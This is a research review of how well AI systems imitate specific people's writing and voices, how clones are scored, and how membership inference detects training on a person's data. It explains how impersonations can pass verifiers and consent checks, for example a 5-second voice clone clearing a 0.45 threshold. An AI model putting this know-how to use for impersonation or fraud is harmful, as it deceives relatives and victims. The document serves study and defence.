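*A* and *B* are the lists of runs. The fraction is the number of runs that occur in both lists divided by the number in the shorter list. Texts that share many runs probably share favourite phrases, spellings and punctuation.

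LambdaG, a newer method, ignores most of the vocabulary. It replaces nouns, verbs and other content words with labels for their part of speech. It then estimates how likely the remaining words, such as "of" and "although", are to follow what comes before them, once from the author's known texts and once from other people's. The score compares the two estimates:

λ = log [ *P*(text | author's habits) / *P*(text | other people's habits) ]

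A positive score means that the text is more probable if the author wrote it, and a negative score means the opposite.

Other verifiers use embeddings. LUAR, the recognizer that worked best for Gupta and Ishihara, learned its embeddings from Reddit posts without being given a list of style features. It can therefore rely on topic as well as style, for example by using the word "trout" to identify a user who always writes about fishing. Genre can also mislead a verifier, because two business emails resemble each other more than an email resembles a blog post, regardless of who wrote them.

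Researchers can limit the influence of topic by masking content words, as LambdaG does. Zeng and Nini masked them for all three of their non-neural methods, but not for embeddings, which depend on word meanings. Researchers can also test on texts about different subjects. In the collection that Gupta and Ishihara used, no reviewer has two reviews in the same product category, so their recognizer's AUC of 0.96 can't come from people reviewing the same kind of product twice.

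### Six chatbots and a hundred reviewers

For the imitation test, Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 Amazon reviewers whose writing was most consistent. They took six typical reviews by each person and split them at random into two groups of three, each totaling about 2,100 words. A chatbot read one group and then wrote a 600- to 900-word review of a product from a category that group didn't cover.

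The researchers tried two prompts. In the simple one, they told the model to learn the writing style and write a new review. In the complex one, they also mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Using these prompts with six models produced 2,400 reviews. A review passed if its distance from the samples was below the researchers' threshold of 0.2648.

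| Model | Average distance (simple / complex prompt) | Reviews that passed (simple / complex) | Sentences identical to one in the samples (simple / complex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
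| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |

Two real reviews by different people are 0.37 apart on average. Claude Opus was about that far from its target, and four models were farther away. If the distances between real reviews follow bell curves of equal width, roughly 7% of reviews by other people would fall below the threshold and pass as the target's. Imitations by five of the six chatbots passed less often than that.

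The models seem to fail partly because they write in their own style, which differs from that of all the human reviewers. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to tell which of the six models, or a human, had written a review. It was right 87% of the time overall and more than 95% for human reviews. Simple word counts worked as well as embeddings.

Some of the clues may be trivial. The twenty most useful features include several contractions, such as "don't", twice, probably because some texts use curly apostrophes and others straight ones. A forger could remove that clue with a search-and-replace.

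Gupta and Ishihara selected only people whose real reviews all lay within the threshold of one another, so a real review by the target would always pass. The low pass rates are therefore not due to an impossible standard. But the models date from the end of 2025, and later models may well do better.

### Copying mistaken for style

About a third of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews passed, far more than any other model's. This may be because Gemini repeated around 700 sentences from the samples word for word under each prompt (last column of the table). As a baseline, Gupta and Ishihara compared each person's two groups of real reviews and found 58 identical sentences across all 100 reviewers.

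Gemini also made small substitutions. It reused one reviewer's long sentence about regretting buying "the Proctor-Silex" but changed those words to "the off-brand torture device". To catch such cases, the researchers divided the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number that occur in either. The highest value for each reviewer averaged 0.33 for people's own reviews and above 0.9 for Gemini.

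The complex prompt's ban on copying hardly affected Gemini, though it reduced Grok's identical sentences from 38 to 2. The researchers didn't rescore Gemini's reviews with the copied sentences removed, so it isn't clear how many would have passed without them.

People repeat themselves, so reusing an author's phrases isn't always a fault in an imitation. A reviewer who keeps writing "happy with this purchase I would buy this again" has made the phrase part of her style. Most of the chatbots repeated the samples less than the reviewers repeated themselves, even under the simple prompt, which did not forbid copying. An imitation that repeats the samples far more than the author repeats herself is probably pasted together from them, and one that repeats them far less may have missed her habits.

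Gupta and Ishihara also found that the more consistent a person's reviews were, the closer the imitations came. The rank correlation between the spread of a person's reviews and the distance of the imitations was 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.38 and 0.51 for four other models. For DeepSeek it was 0.23, which could be chance. Some of this correlation probably comes from the measurement itself, because both quantities are computed from the same embedding and no text can be close to all of an author's samples if those samples are scattered.

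Having an unusual style did not reliably make an author easier or harder to imitate (correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.15). An odd style would therefore not reliably protect Ilse Varga, the invented columnist, though she might be harder to imitate if she wrote each column differently.

### How much of the score comes from the topic

The reviewers wrote in a single genre, but Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested imitations of 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. They gave a model five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth from the summary in that person's style. A verifier then judged whether the same person had written the imitation and the real sixth text. An authorship attribution system also ranked all the writers in the collection by how likely each was to have written the imitation.

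Four of the six models also did the task without the five samples. The results for GPT-4o are typical:

| Genre | Verifier accepts: no samples | Verifier accepts: five samples | Right author in top five: no samples | Right author in top five: five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93% | 95% | 84% | 87% |
| Email | 85% | 96% | 29% | 60% |
| Forums | 57% | 64% | 19% | 27% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% | 17% | 39% |

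Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with forums and blogs. The results without writing samples make this less convincing. The verifier accepted 93% of the news articles written without samples, even though the model couldn't have been imitating a journalist whose work it hadn't seen. The summary supplied the topic, and the model could already write in a general news style. Wang and colleagues say the attribution system succeeded without samples largely because journalists tend to cover distinct topics.

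Comparing the model's scores with and without the writing samples shows how much it learned from them. By the verifier's measure, the samples raised the score by 2 percentage points for news and 11 for blogs. This doesn't prove that journalists are harder to imitate than bloggers, because news had little room to improve. The model would have reached most of the 95% without the samples, but they helped with informal writing too.

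Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten, and all their measures stayed nearly flat. Similarly, *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts per author in the prompt and found that performance peaked at five. The paper's speculative explanation is that further excerpts may add no new information about the style or may exceed the input length the model handles well.

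Wang and colleagues found that random samples worked better than samples on the same subject as the text to be written. The right author appeared in the top five for 69% of emails with random samples, but for only 36% with same-subject samples. They suspect that samples on a single subject show too little of the author's range.

Samples of a person's writing seem to work better than a description of the person. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) had models write the next comment in discussions between Wikipedia editors. The comments resembled the real ones more closely when the model was given the editor's past comments than when it was given a profile, but the resemblance was still slight. The study was mainly about groups of editors because the researchers were wary of making individuals easier to impersonate.

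### Verifiers that may be detecting machine text

To keep topic from helping the imitator, Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of one person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite somebody else's text as if that person had written it. They tried four prompts, ranging from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model planned, drafted and voted on several versions. Six verifiers then judged the results.

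The verifiers mostly rejected the imitations, most firmly for tweets and least firmly for emails, although one of them, AdHominem, usually gave an inconclusive result. No prompt was consistently better than the others. Every imitation in a genre was a rewrite of the same source text, so the results come from only three source texts. Using the same text made the targets comparable, but a different one might have been easier or harder to disguise.

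Two of the verifiers, LUAR and STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations, in relative terms. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR correctly rejected at most 59% of the real emails by other people. It was weak at telling human authors apart on these emails, so its success against GPT-4o can't be due to precise recognition of each employee's style.

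A likely reason, Zeng and Nini found, is that GPT-4o's texts had more distinct words and less repetition than the target authors' texts in all three genres. People reuse favourite words and constructions, so a text without such repetition looks unlike anybody's writing. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR may partly be detecting machine-written text. Gupta and Ishihara's recognizer was a version of LUAR, so this would also explain why most of their chatbots scored worse than a stranger.

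If this is right, a verifier may reject an imitation either because the model failed to learn the person's habits or because it learned some of them but still sounded like a machine. A model could then do much better against the verifier by sounding less like a machine, without learning more about the author's habits. A verifier's rejection also offers little protection to someone whose relatives receive a forged message, because they won't analyse its vocabulary. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara tested whether people would believe the imitations.

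### Why the success rates differ so much

The contrast is sharpest for email. Wang and colleagues and Zeng and Nini both had GPT-4o imitate employees of Enron, the American energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. The verifiers accepted 96% of the imitations in Wang and colleagues' experiment but rejected most of those in Zeng and Nini's.

Content probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues' imitations covered the same matters as the real email the verifier compared them with, and 85% passed even without samples. Zeng and Nini's imitations covered matters from a stranger's email. Wang and colleagues also trained their verifiers on other emails by the same employees, so the verifiers could learn each person's usual subjects. Zeng and Nini used established forensic methods and masked the content words for half of those methods.

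The imitator's aim also matters. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin and colleagues, 2025), cited by Gupta and Ishihara, reports success rates of up to 78% in getting verifiers to accept impersonations written by open-source language models. Those impersonations were designed to fool the verifiers, while the other studies simply asked a chatbot to write like someone. Because 78% is the highest rate reported, it isn't comparable with an average over many authors. It does show that the near-zero rates for ordinary prompting don't rule out success by a determined attacker.

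### Training on one author's books

The experiments above all used prompts or attacks on a verifier. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and used human readers as judges. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate them.

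For each author, the researchers picked a real passage and summarized its content. The human writers and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received this summary, twenty excerpts from the author's work and a description of the author's style. They then wrote a passage of up to 450 words with the same content.

For fine-tuning, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. During training, the model received a description and the author's name and had to produce the passage. The researchers left out the passage they planned to use in the test but kept the rest of the book it came from.

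Readers saw two imitations side by side, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style and voice. In a separate task, they chose the better-written imitation. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from an online platform.

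The study reports the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI text with probability *p*, the odds of that choice are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds ratio here divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one:

OR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [(1 − *p*)/*p*] = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means a preference for the human text. Because the ratio is the square of the odds, it makes preferences look stronger than they were. After fine-tuning, the experts' odds ratio for stylistic fidelity was 8.16, but they chose the AI text 74% of the time, which is nearly three times as often as the human text, not eight.

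| Readers and question | Odds ratio with prompting (AI chosen) | Odds ratio after fine-tuning (AI chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The percentages after fine-tuning come from the study, and those for prompting are calculated from the formula. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives the experiment's results as percentages, with a smaller group of general readers. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases with prompting and the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. The figures differ somewhat between the two accounts, but the preference reverses after fine-tuning in both.

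The AI text was compared with human imitations, and the author's own passage was shown only as a reference, so the 74% is not the share of readers who would take the AI text for Atwood's. A model can beat a talented student at imitating Atwood and still be easy to tell from her. The result also can't be converted into a pass rate like those from verifiers. The model had more material than the writers, since it trained on everything the author had published and they received twenty excerpts, although they could take as long as they liked.

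Unlike Gemini 3 Pro, the fine-tuned models did not win by copying. Phrases from the author's books made up at most 10% of the words in any test passage, and none of the words for five of the authors. However, fine-tuning on an author can make a model reproduce text verbatim, and these figures were measured after the researchers had replaced any passage where they found such text.

Some of the gain probably came from the writing sounding less like a chatbot's. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the more machine-like Pangram rated the text, the less the experts liked it, and clichés explained part of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a detectable role.

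Experts who dislike clichés may choose the text with fewer of them as closer to the author, regardless of how much it sounds like her. To separate this effect from actual resemblance, one could fine-tune a model on a different novelist and see how often readers still preferred its imitation of Atwood. If they often did, much of the improvement would have little to do with her books.

### Why the amount of text seemed not to matter

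Of the 30 fine-tuned models, 29 beat the human imitators on stylistic fidelity in more than half of comparisons, and the median model won 83%. The number of published words in an author's training corpus was almost unrelated to the improvement over prompting (correlation below 0.1).

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the AI's raw text would still need a lot of editing to become a book.

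The smallest corpus in the study was two whole books, by Tony Tulathimutte, and the larger ones included Haruki Murakami's 22. The flat relation between corpus size and imitation quality therefore does not show that a small amount of text, such as a few essays, is enough. If imitation requires some minimum amount of text below two books, every author in the study had written more than that.

These authors are also famous, so GPT-4o's original training data could have included their books, along with reviews and extracts. Fine-tuning might then mainly bring out what the model had already learned. If so, the size of the new corpus would not matter for a Nobel laureate, but it might for an obscure writer. Varga's weekly 700-word column would add up to two books of ordinary length in about three to four years. That would be enough text for the method, but the study gives no evidence of how well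 it would work on a writer whose work was not in the model's original training data.

Several features of the experiment could also hide a real effect of corpus size. The experiment used only one passage from each fine-tuned model, so an author's result depends partly on how that passage turned out. A quarter of the models won at least 94% of comparisons, which left little room for more text to help. The researchers trained once on the books of Atwood, Murakami, Rushdie and Kazuo Ishiguro but three times on everyone else's, which narrowed the differences in how much training the models received.

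Dhillon seems not fully convinced that corpus size makes no difference. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon said that the model struggled with Tulathimutte's style partly because there were fewer books to train on. Dhillon also cited Tulathimutte's transgressive humour and internet slang, which could explain the weak result on their own. This one case can't show whether corpus size matters. A better test would be to train models on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 words by the same person, preferably someone whose work was not in the original training data.

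### Matching a person's words, opinions and memories

A text can sound like a person and still express views that the person doesn't hold. In most of the experiments above, the researchers supplied the content or judged only the style, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model can predict what someone would say. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this for "digital twins", models meant to reply as a particular person would. The models were given someone's past posts or chats, or a fictional character's lines and background, and then responded to something new. In one version, they picked the real reply from four options.

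Du and colleagues labelled each item with the abilities it required. Models did best at matching vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching tone and recalling facts from the person's past, so style and content each had easier and harder parts. A digital twin of Varga might use her words and express her political views, but get her tone wrong and fail to recall what she had told readers a month earlier.

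In the multiple-choice version, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On a subset of questions that people also attempted, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, and the majority vote of the human participants was right 66% of the time. When the models wrote their own replies, GPT-5 ranked first, but it also judged the replies.

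## Voices: what a few seconds of speech supply

A chatbot usually failed to write like a specific person when given a few thousand words of that person's writing. Many speech models need only 3 to 30 seconds of audio to produce a recognizable version of a stranger's voice, so how well they imitate someone depends more on the recording the user supplies than on how much of the training data comes from that person.

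### How a model clones a voice it has never heard

Older text-to-speech systems could speak only in the voices of a fixed list of people, whom the developers had recorded in advance. Modern ones take two inputs, which Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, write as

*s_gen* = *F*(*t_syn*, *s_ref*; *θ*)

Here *t_syn* is the text to read, *s_ref* is the reference sample, *θ* stands for the model's weights and *s_gen* is the generated speech. The text supplies the words, the sample supplies the voice, and the weights hold a general ability to combine them.

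The model learns to do this from other people's speech. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Voicebox, a model designed at Meta, on about 50,000 hours of English from some 7,000 speakers. At each training step, the model receives a recording with a stretch missing and the full transcript, and has to fill the gap. The missing stretch is in the same voice as the rest, so the model does well only if it matches that voice. After training on thousands of speakers, it can do this for someone new. To clone Ilse Varga, the invented radio presenter, a user would supply three seconds of her programme as the surrounding sound and a new sentence as the transcript of the gap.

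Other designs compress the sample first. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a recording and its transcript into eight lists of numbers, which guide the generator in place of the recording. During training, the model encodes one recording and has to produce another by the same speaker. Repeating the words of the first recording doesn't help, so the eight lists have to contain information about the voice.

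How much a person appears in the training data matters less for imitating their voice than for generating their face from their name, because the recording supplies the voice. Kim and colleagues gave their Voicebox model 3-second clips of people who were not in its training data. The clones' average similarity to those speakers was 0.649, compared with an average of 0.66 between two real recordings of the same person. For ten people who were in the training data, retraining the model without them lowered the score only from 0.708 to 0.687.

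The training data as a whole still matters. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system trained entirely on Turkish speech. When cloning a voice from an English recording, it scored only 0.41 for similarity. A model more than four times as large, which had learned 30 languages before the company trained it further on Turkish, scored 0.64. The larger model's size may explain part of the difference. Still, for Varga, training on many speakers of her language may matter more than training on her own voice.

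### How researchers score a clone

Speaker similarity is the usual similarity score, which a voice recognizer (also called a speaker-verification model) gives to the clone and a real recording.

Researchers also check that the clone says the right words. They transcribe it with speech-recognition software and calculate the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words, and *N* is the number of words in the text. Some studies count characters instead. This check mattered for the Turkish system, which at first treated the sample as the start of a recording and continued it. Users complained about gaps, and Saygili and colleagues found that the system was skipping 21.9% of the words. When they used the sample only as a guide to the voice, the figure fell to 1.7%. On clean samples, similarity was about 0.57 both before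 and after the change, so the similarity score did not reveal the problem.

The third measure is listeners' ratings of similarity and naturalness, usually from 1 to 5. These ratings also need careful interpretation. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 25 listeners rated similarity to a sample, giving clones of people outside the training data an average of 4.47 and real recordings 3.70. A clone can't sound more like a person than the person does, but it can reproduce the sample's mood and the sound of its microphone and room, all of which may differ in another real recording. Kim and colleagues had told the listeners to consider background noise and acoustic conditions. As with photographs, it is fairer to compare the clone with a different recording of the person.

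### How similarity grows with the length of the sample

Ma and colleagues took one recording from each of 30 people and cut excerpts of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from its beginning. The model used each excerpt to generate speech for the same four sentences, and the researchers compared the results with a separate real recording. Saygili and colleagues ran a similar test with four speakers. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports listeners' ratings, and *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) covers a system that generates video with sound.

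| Study | Scored by | Result by length of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | WavLM-based recognizer | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 |
| Saygili and colleagues | ECAPA recognizer | 5 s: 0.56; 20–30 s: 0.64–0.67 |
| *MambaVoiceCloning* | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 |
| *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* | Resemblyzer recognizer | Rises from 1 s, nearly flat after 4 s |

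Kim and colleagues also used a recognizer based on WavLM, so their scores for real recordings provide a rough scale for the first row. Two recordings of the same person averaged 0.66, with the middle half of the scores between 0.57 and 0.76. Recordings of different people averaged 0.09. A clone made from 3 seconds of speech is therefore much closer to the person than a stranger would be, and one made from 24 seconds reaches the lower part of the range for real recordings of the same person. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different collections of speech.

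The 3-second score of 0.378 is well below the 0.649 for Voicebox, also from 3 seconds. The models differ, and so do the comparisons. Ma and colleagues used a separate recording of the person, which is harder to match than the sample itself. Their curve probably also understates how much a longer sample helps, because even the "3-second" clones drew partly on the longer recording. Besides the eight lists, their generator receives an ordinary speaker embedding, which they always computed from the full 24 seconds.

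The ECAPA row has no average for real pairs, but Saygili and colleagues give a decision threshold. Before their company fine-tunes a clone, the customer must read a random sentence aloud, and the reading must score at least 0.45 against the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 speakers, this threshold accepted 0.45% of pairs of different people. If the check uses the same recognizer, the average clone made from 5 seconds of speech would pass, since it scores 0.56. The company blocks its own service from speaking the sentence, but a fraudster could use another company's service.

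The point at which a longer sample stops helping varies a lot between systems. In the listening test, the gain from 6 to 8 seconds was 0.01, far smaller than the margin of error of 0.09. For the video system, the researchers suspect that the component that encodes the voice limits how well very short samples work. In *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (2026), which covers changing the voice in an existing recording (voice conversion), similarity fell sharply with less than 10 seconds of the target's speech and improved little beyond 40.

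A longer sample can make the result worse. The Turkish system works with up to 30 seconds of speech, but with a minute it got 47% of the characters wrong. The quality of the sample also matters. The cleanest 20 seconds of a recording gave a similarity of 0.672, compared with 0.637 for the first 20 seconds. Someone cloning Varga's voice could choose from years of studio recordings, but for most private people they might have to use a noisy phone message.

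### Training on minutes or hours of speech

A user with more recorded speech can fine-tune the model on it. Research on fine-tuning has produced scattered results, but not a full curve showing how similarity changes with the number of minutes of speech.

The Turkish company trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on one to five minutes of a customer's speech. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. For four speakers, adapters raised the average similarity measured by the ECAPA recognizer from 0.651 to 0.770. But one speaker's adapter scored lower after training on 580 seconds of speech (0.68) than after training on 78 seconds (0.72). Saygili and colleagues suggest that matching the recording session matters more than the amount of audio. If so, part of the average gain may come from matching the room and microphone, because the company tests each adapter on a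 tenth of the customer's upload, held back from training.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, found that training on much more speech barely improved similarity. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-TTS for each of 37 speakers, using an average of about 1.7 hours of speech per speaker, and compared it with the original model working from a 10-second sample. Similarity, measured by the speaker recognizer ERes2Net, rose from 0.56 to 0.57 for Chinese speakers and from 0.77 to 0.78 for English speakers. The fine-tuned copies also made more word errors in both languages. Qwen3-TTS may have been better than the small Turkish model at cloning from a short sample, leaving less room for fine-tuning to improve it.

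Some developers still ask for a lot of speech. The *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) recommends about an hour of high-quality audio for a "premium" voice. The developers first adjusted no more than 5% of the model's weights, but this barely improved style and emotion, so they now adjust about 15%. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made the output noisier for speakers whose samples contained noise.

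Outsiders can often detect whose speech a model was fine-tuned on, as Cai and colleagues show.

### What the similarity score leaves out

The extra speech did improve ratings of prosody, meaning rhythm, emphasis and intonation, in the experiment by Chen, Xu and colleagues. Listeners heard each clone beside a real recording of the same sentence and rated how well the prosody matched. Fine-tuning raised the average from 2.94 to 3.47 out of 5 for Chinese and from 3.13 to 3.27 for English. The researchers' own model, which used a 10-minute sample and no fine-tuning on the speaker, averaged 3.53 in both languages. Only three listeners rated each clone, so the small English gain is weak evidence of improvement.

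The researchers also varied the length of the speech sample given to their model, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Most measures of prosody improved up to about 10 minutes, but similarity stayed roughly flat, partly because the model is designed to get timbre from a separate component.

It also makes sense, because a person's timbre is much the same in every clip, while a habit such as pausing before the last word of a joke shows up only over many sentences. A short clip also conveys how the person was speaking at that moment. When Ma and colleagues used samples of people reading fast, the clones' new sentences were 7.0% shorter than with ordinary samples, and with slow samples they were 13.4% longer. A clone of Varga made from a solemn news item might therefore sound solemn when reading the football results.

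Because recognizers largely ignore rhythm, Carbonneau and colleagues proposed an additional measure, U3D, that compares speakers' rhythm patterns.

Accent is another weak point for speaker recognizers. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) compares their embedding scores with listeners' ratings of how well generated speech matched a real speaker's accent and voice. The correlations were weak or negative for both. Recording conditions and noise removal may have contributed, so the recognizers might do better on other material. The listeners also didn't fully separate accent from voice, since the two ratings had a correlation of 0.57 across 40 pairs of recordings.

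*Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) examines voice clones from three commercial systems, including ElevenLabs. Clones of accented speakers were farther from the originals than clones of standard speakers were, as measured by several recognizers. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for variation among each speaker's real recordings. They warn against using embedding distance to measure whether a clone keeps the accent.

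Scores can also fall when the voice hasn't changed. Asking the Turkish system for a different speaking style lowered a voice's similarity to its plain version from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. Saygili and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into differences below about 0.05. By that standard, the 0.01 gain from fine-tuning on 1.7 hours of speech is not evidence of a better likeness.

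### Whether listeners take the clone for the person

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) directly tested how well clones match a speaker's identity. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans, using only each speaker's first two recordings.

In the identity study, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. For pairs of different people, the researchers picked voices that a recognizer rated as similar, which made the task harder.

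| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 86–100% |
| A real clip and that person's clone | 83% | 69–100% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding people | 11% | 0–22% |

The clones were much closer to the real speakers than to similar-sounding strangers, but listeners matched them to the speaker less consistently than they matched real clips. About 59% of listeners answered "same person" every time they heard two real clips of one speaker, and 27% did so every time they heard a real clip and its clone. Each listener heard only about seven pairs of each kind, so one wrong answer lowers a listener's score by about 14 percentage points.

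The other 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Because they also mistook 32.6% of the real clips for AI, they were only about 1.9 times as likely to call a clip AI-generated when it was a clone as when it was real.

The clips averaged about five seconds. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. But the listeners in both studies didn't know the speakers, and they were concentrating on the voice, which someone who gets an alarming call from a "relative" may not do. Varga's family might catch a wrong turn of phrase that these listeners would miss, or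 might be too worried to notice it.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners under some conditions could not tell AI-generated voices from real ones, and they tended to call clones human. Clones did not sound more human than real voices overall, though some sounded more human than the people they copied. Brief training may not help listeners much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed their brain responses to synthetic speech but didn't improve their ability to identify it.

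Developers' own listening tests often don't measure how closely a voice resembles a specific person. Microsoft reports that the voices of *MAI Voice 2.1* were "equally or more human-like" than human recordings in 50.3% of comparisons, counting ties in the model's favour. This figure measures whether a voice sounds human, which it can do without resembling the person it is supposed to copy.

### How developers test for unwanted imitation

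A voice assistant constantly hears the user's voice but, unlike a cloning service, isn't supposed to copy it. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in which the model did so by accident during testing. In one, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

OpenAI's solution was to allow only preset voices made with actors. While the model is speaking, a classifier compares its speech with the chosen preset and stops the output if they don't match. This is simpler than detecting imitation, because the classifier needs a reference only for the preset voice, rather than recordings of everyone the model might copy.

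OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, human recordings and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. It reported a recall of 1.0, meaning the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the test. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 20 to 25 was false. These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not how often GPT-4o imitated a user's voice or how close the resemblance was. Because the test mixed accidental imitations with other presets and unrelated human voices, it is also unclear how many detections involved imitation of a user.

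OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that listen and speak at the same time. Internal and external testers tried to make the models impersonate people, with the surrounding safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that the models complied with its policy on voice cloning and impersonation "by default", but gives no success rates, similarity scores or number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether they imitate users less often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, which has its own card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

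Companies that sell voice cloning are selling close imitations, so their safeguards concern permission. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) describes a model that clones voices from clips of 5 to 60 seconds, and customers have to apply for access to that feature. The Turkish company requires the live reading only for its fine-tuned clones. For an instant clone, which needs as little as 3 seconds of audio, users only have to state that they have the speaker's consent.

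## Testing whether a person's data was used in training

A good clone of Ilse Varga's voice is poor evidence that a company trained on her broadcasts, because many speech models can clone people they never trained on. A tester can instead use membership inference, which looks for traces that training leaves in a model's behaviour. These traces are strong when a developer has fine-tuned a model on data from a small group of people, but faint for most of the web text originally used to train large language models.

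### From one text to one person

A language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it, and together these predictions give the whole text a probability. Training raises the probability of the training texts, so early membership tests flagged any text whose probability exceeded a fixed level. These tests could also flag predictable texts that weren't in the training data, such as a weather forecast full of stock phrases, because almost any model gives such texts a high probability.

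Comparing several models on the same text works better. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and records how well each one fits the text. The tester then checks which group the target model's fit resembles more.

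LiRA tests one text at a time. Varga would more likely ask whether a company trained on any of her columns, and she may not know which ones to check. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, designed a test for a whole person, which needs only some samples of her writing. They don't have to be the texts in the training set. The score is

*T* = (1/*m*) Σ log [ *p_θ*(*x_i*) / *p_ref*(*x_i*) ]

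Here *x_1* to *x_m* are the tester's samples, *p_θ* is the probability of a sample under the target model, and *p_ref* is its probability under a reference model never trained on the person's data. Kandpal and colleagues used the model before fine-tuning as the reference. The test works because a model trained on some of Varga's columns also gets better at predicting the others, which share her phrases and subjects.

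Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on newspaper columns, and Varga tests it with three of hers. The figures are invented.

| Column | Log-probability, fine-tuned model | Log-probability, reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1,480 | −1,500 | +20 |
| Second | −1,615 | −1,610 | −5 |
| Third | −1,390 | −1,420 | +30 |

The average difference is +15, so the fine-tuned model fits her writing better than the reference model does. But fine-tuning on newspaper columns would probably improve the fit to any columnist, so Varga needs scores for columnists whose work the company did not use. If 4 out of 100 of these columnists score +15 or more, a threshold of +15 would wrongly flag 4% of columnists who weren't in the data.

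### Why one accusation needs a low false positive rate

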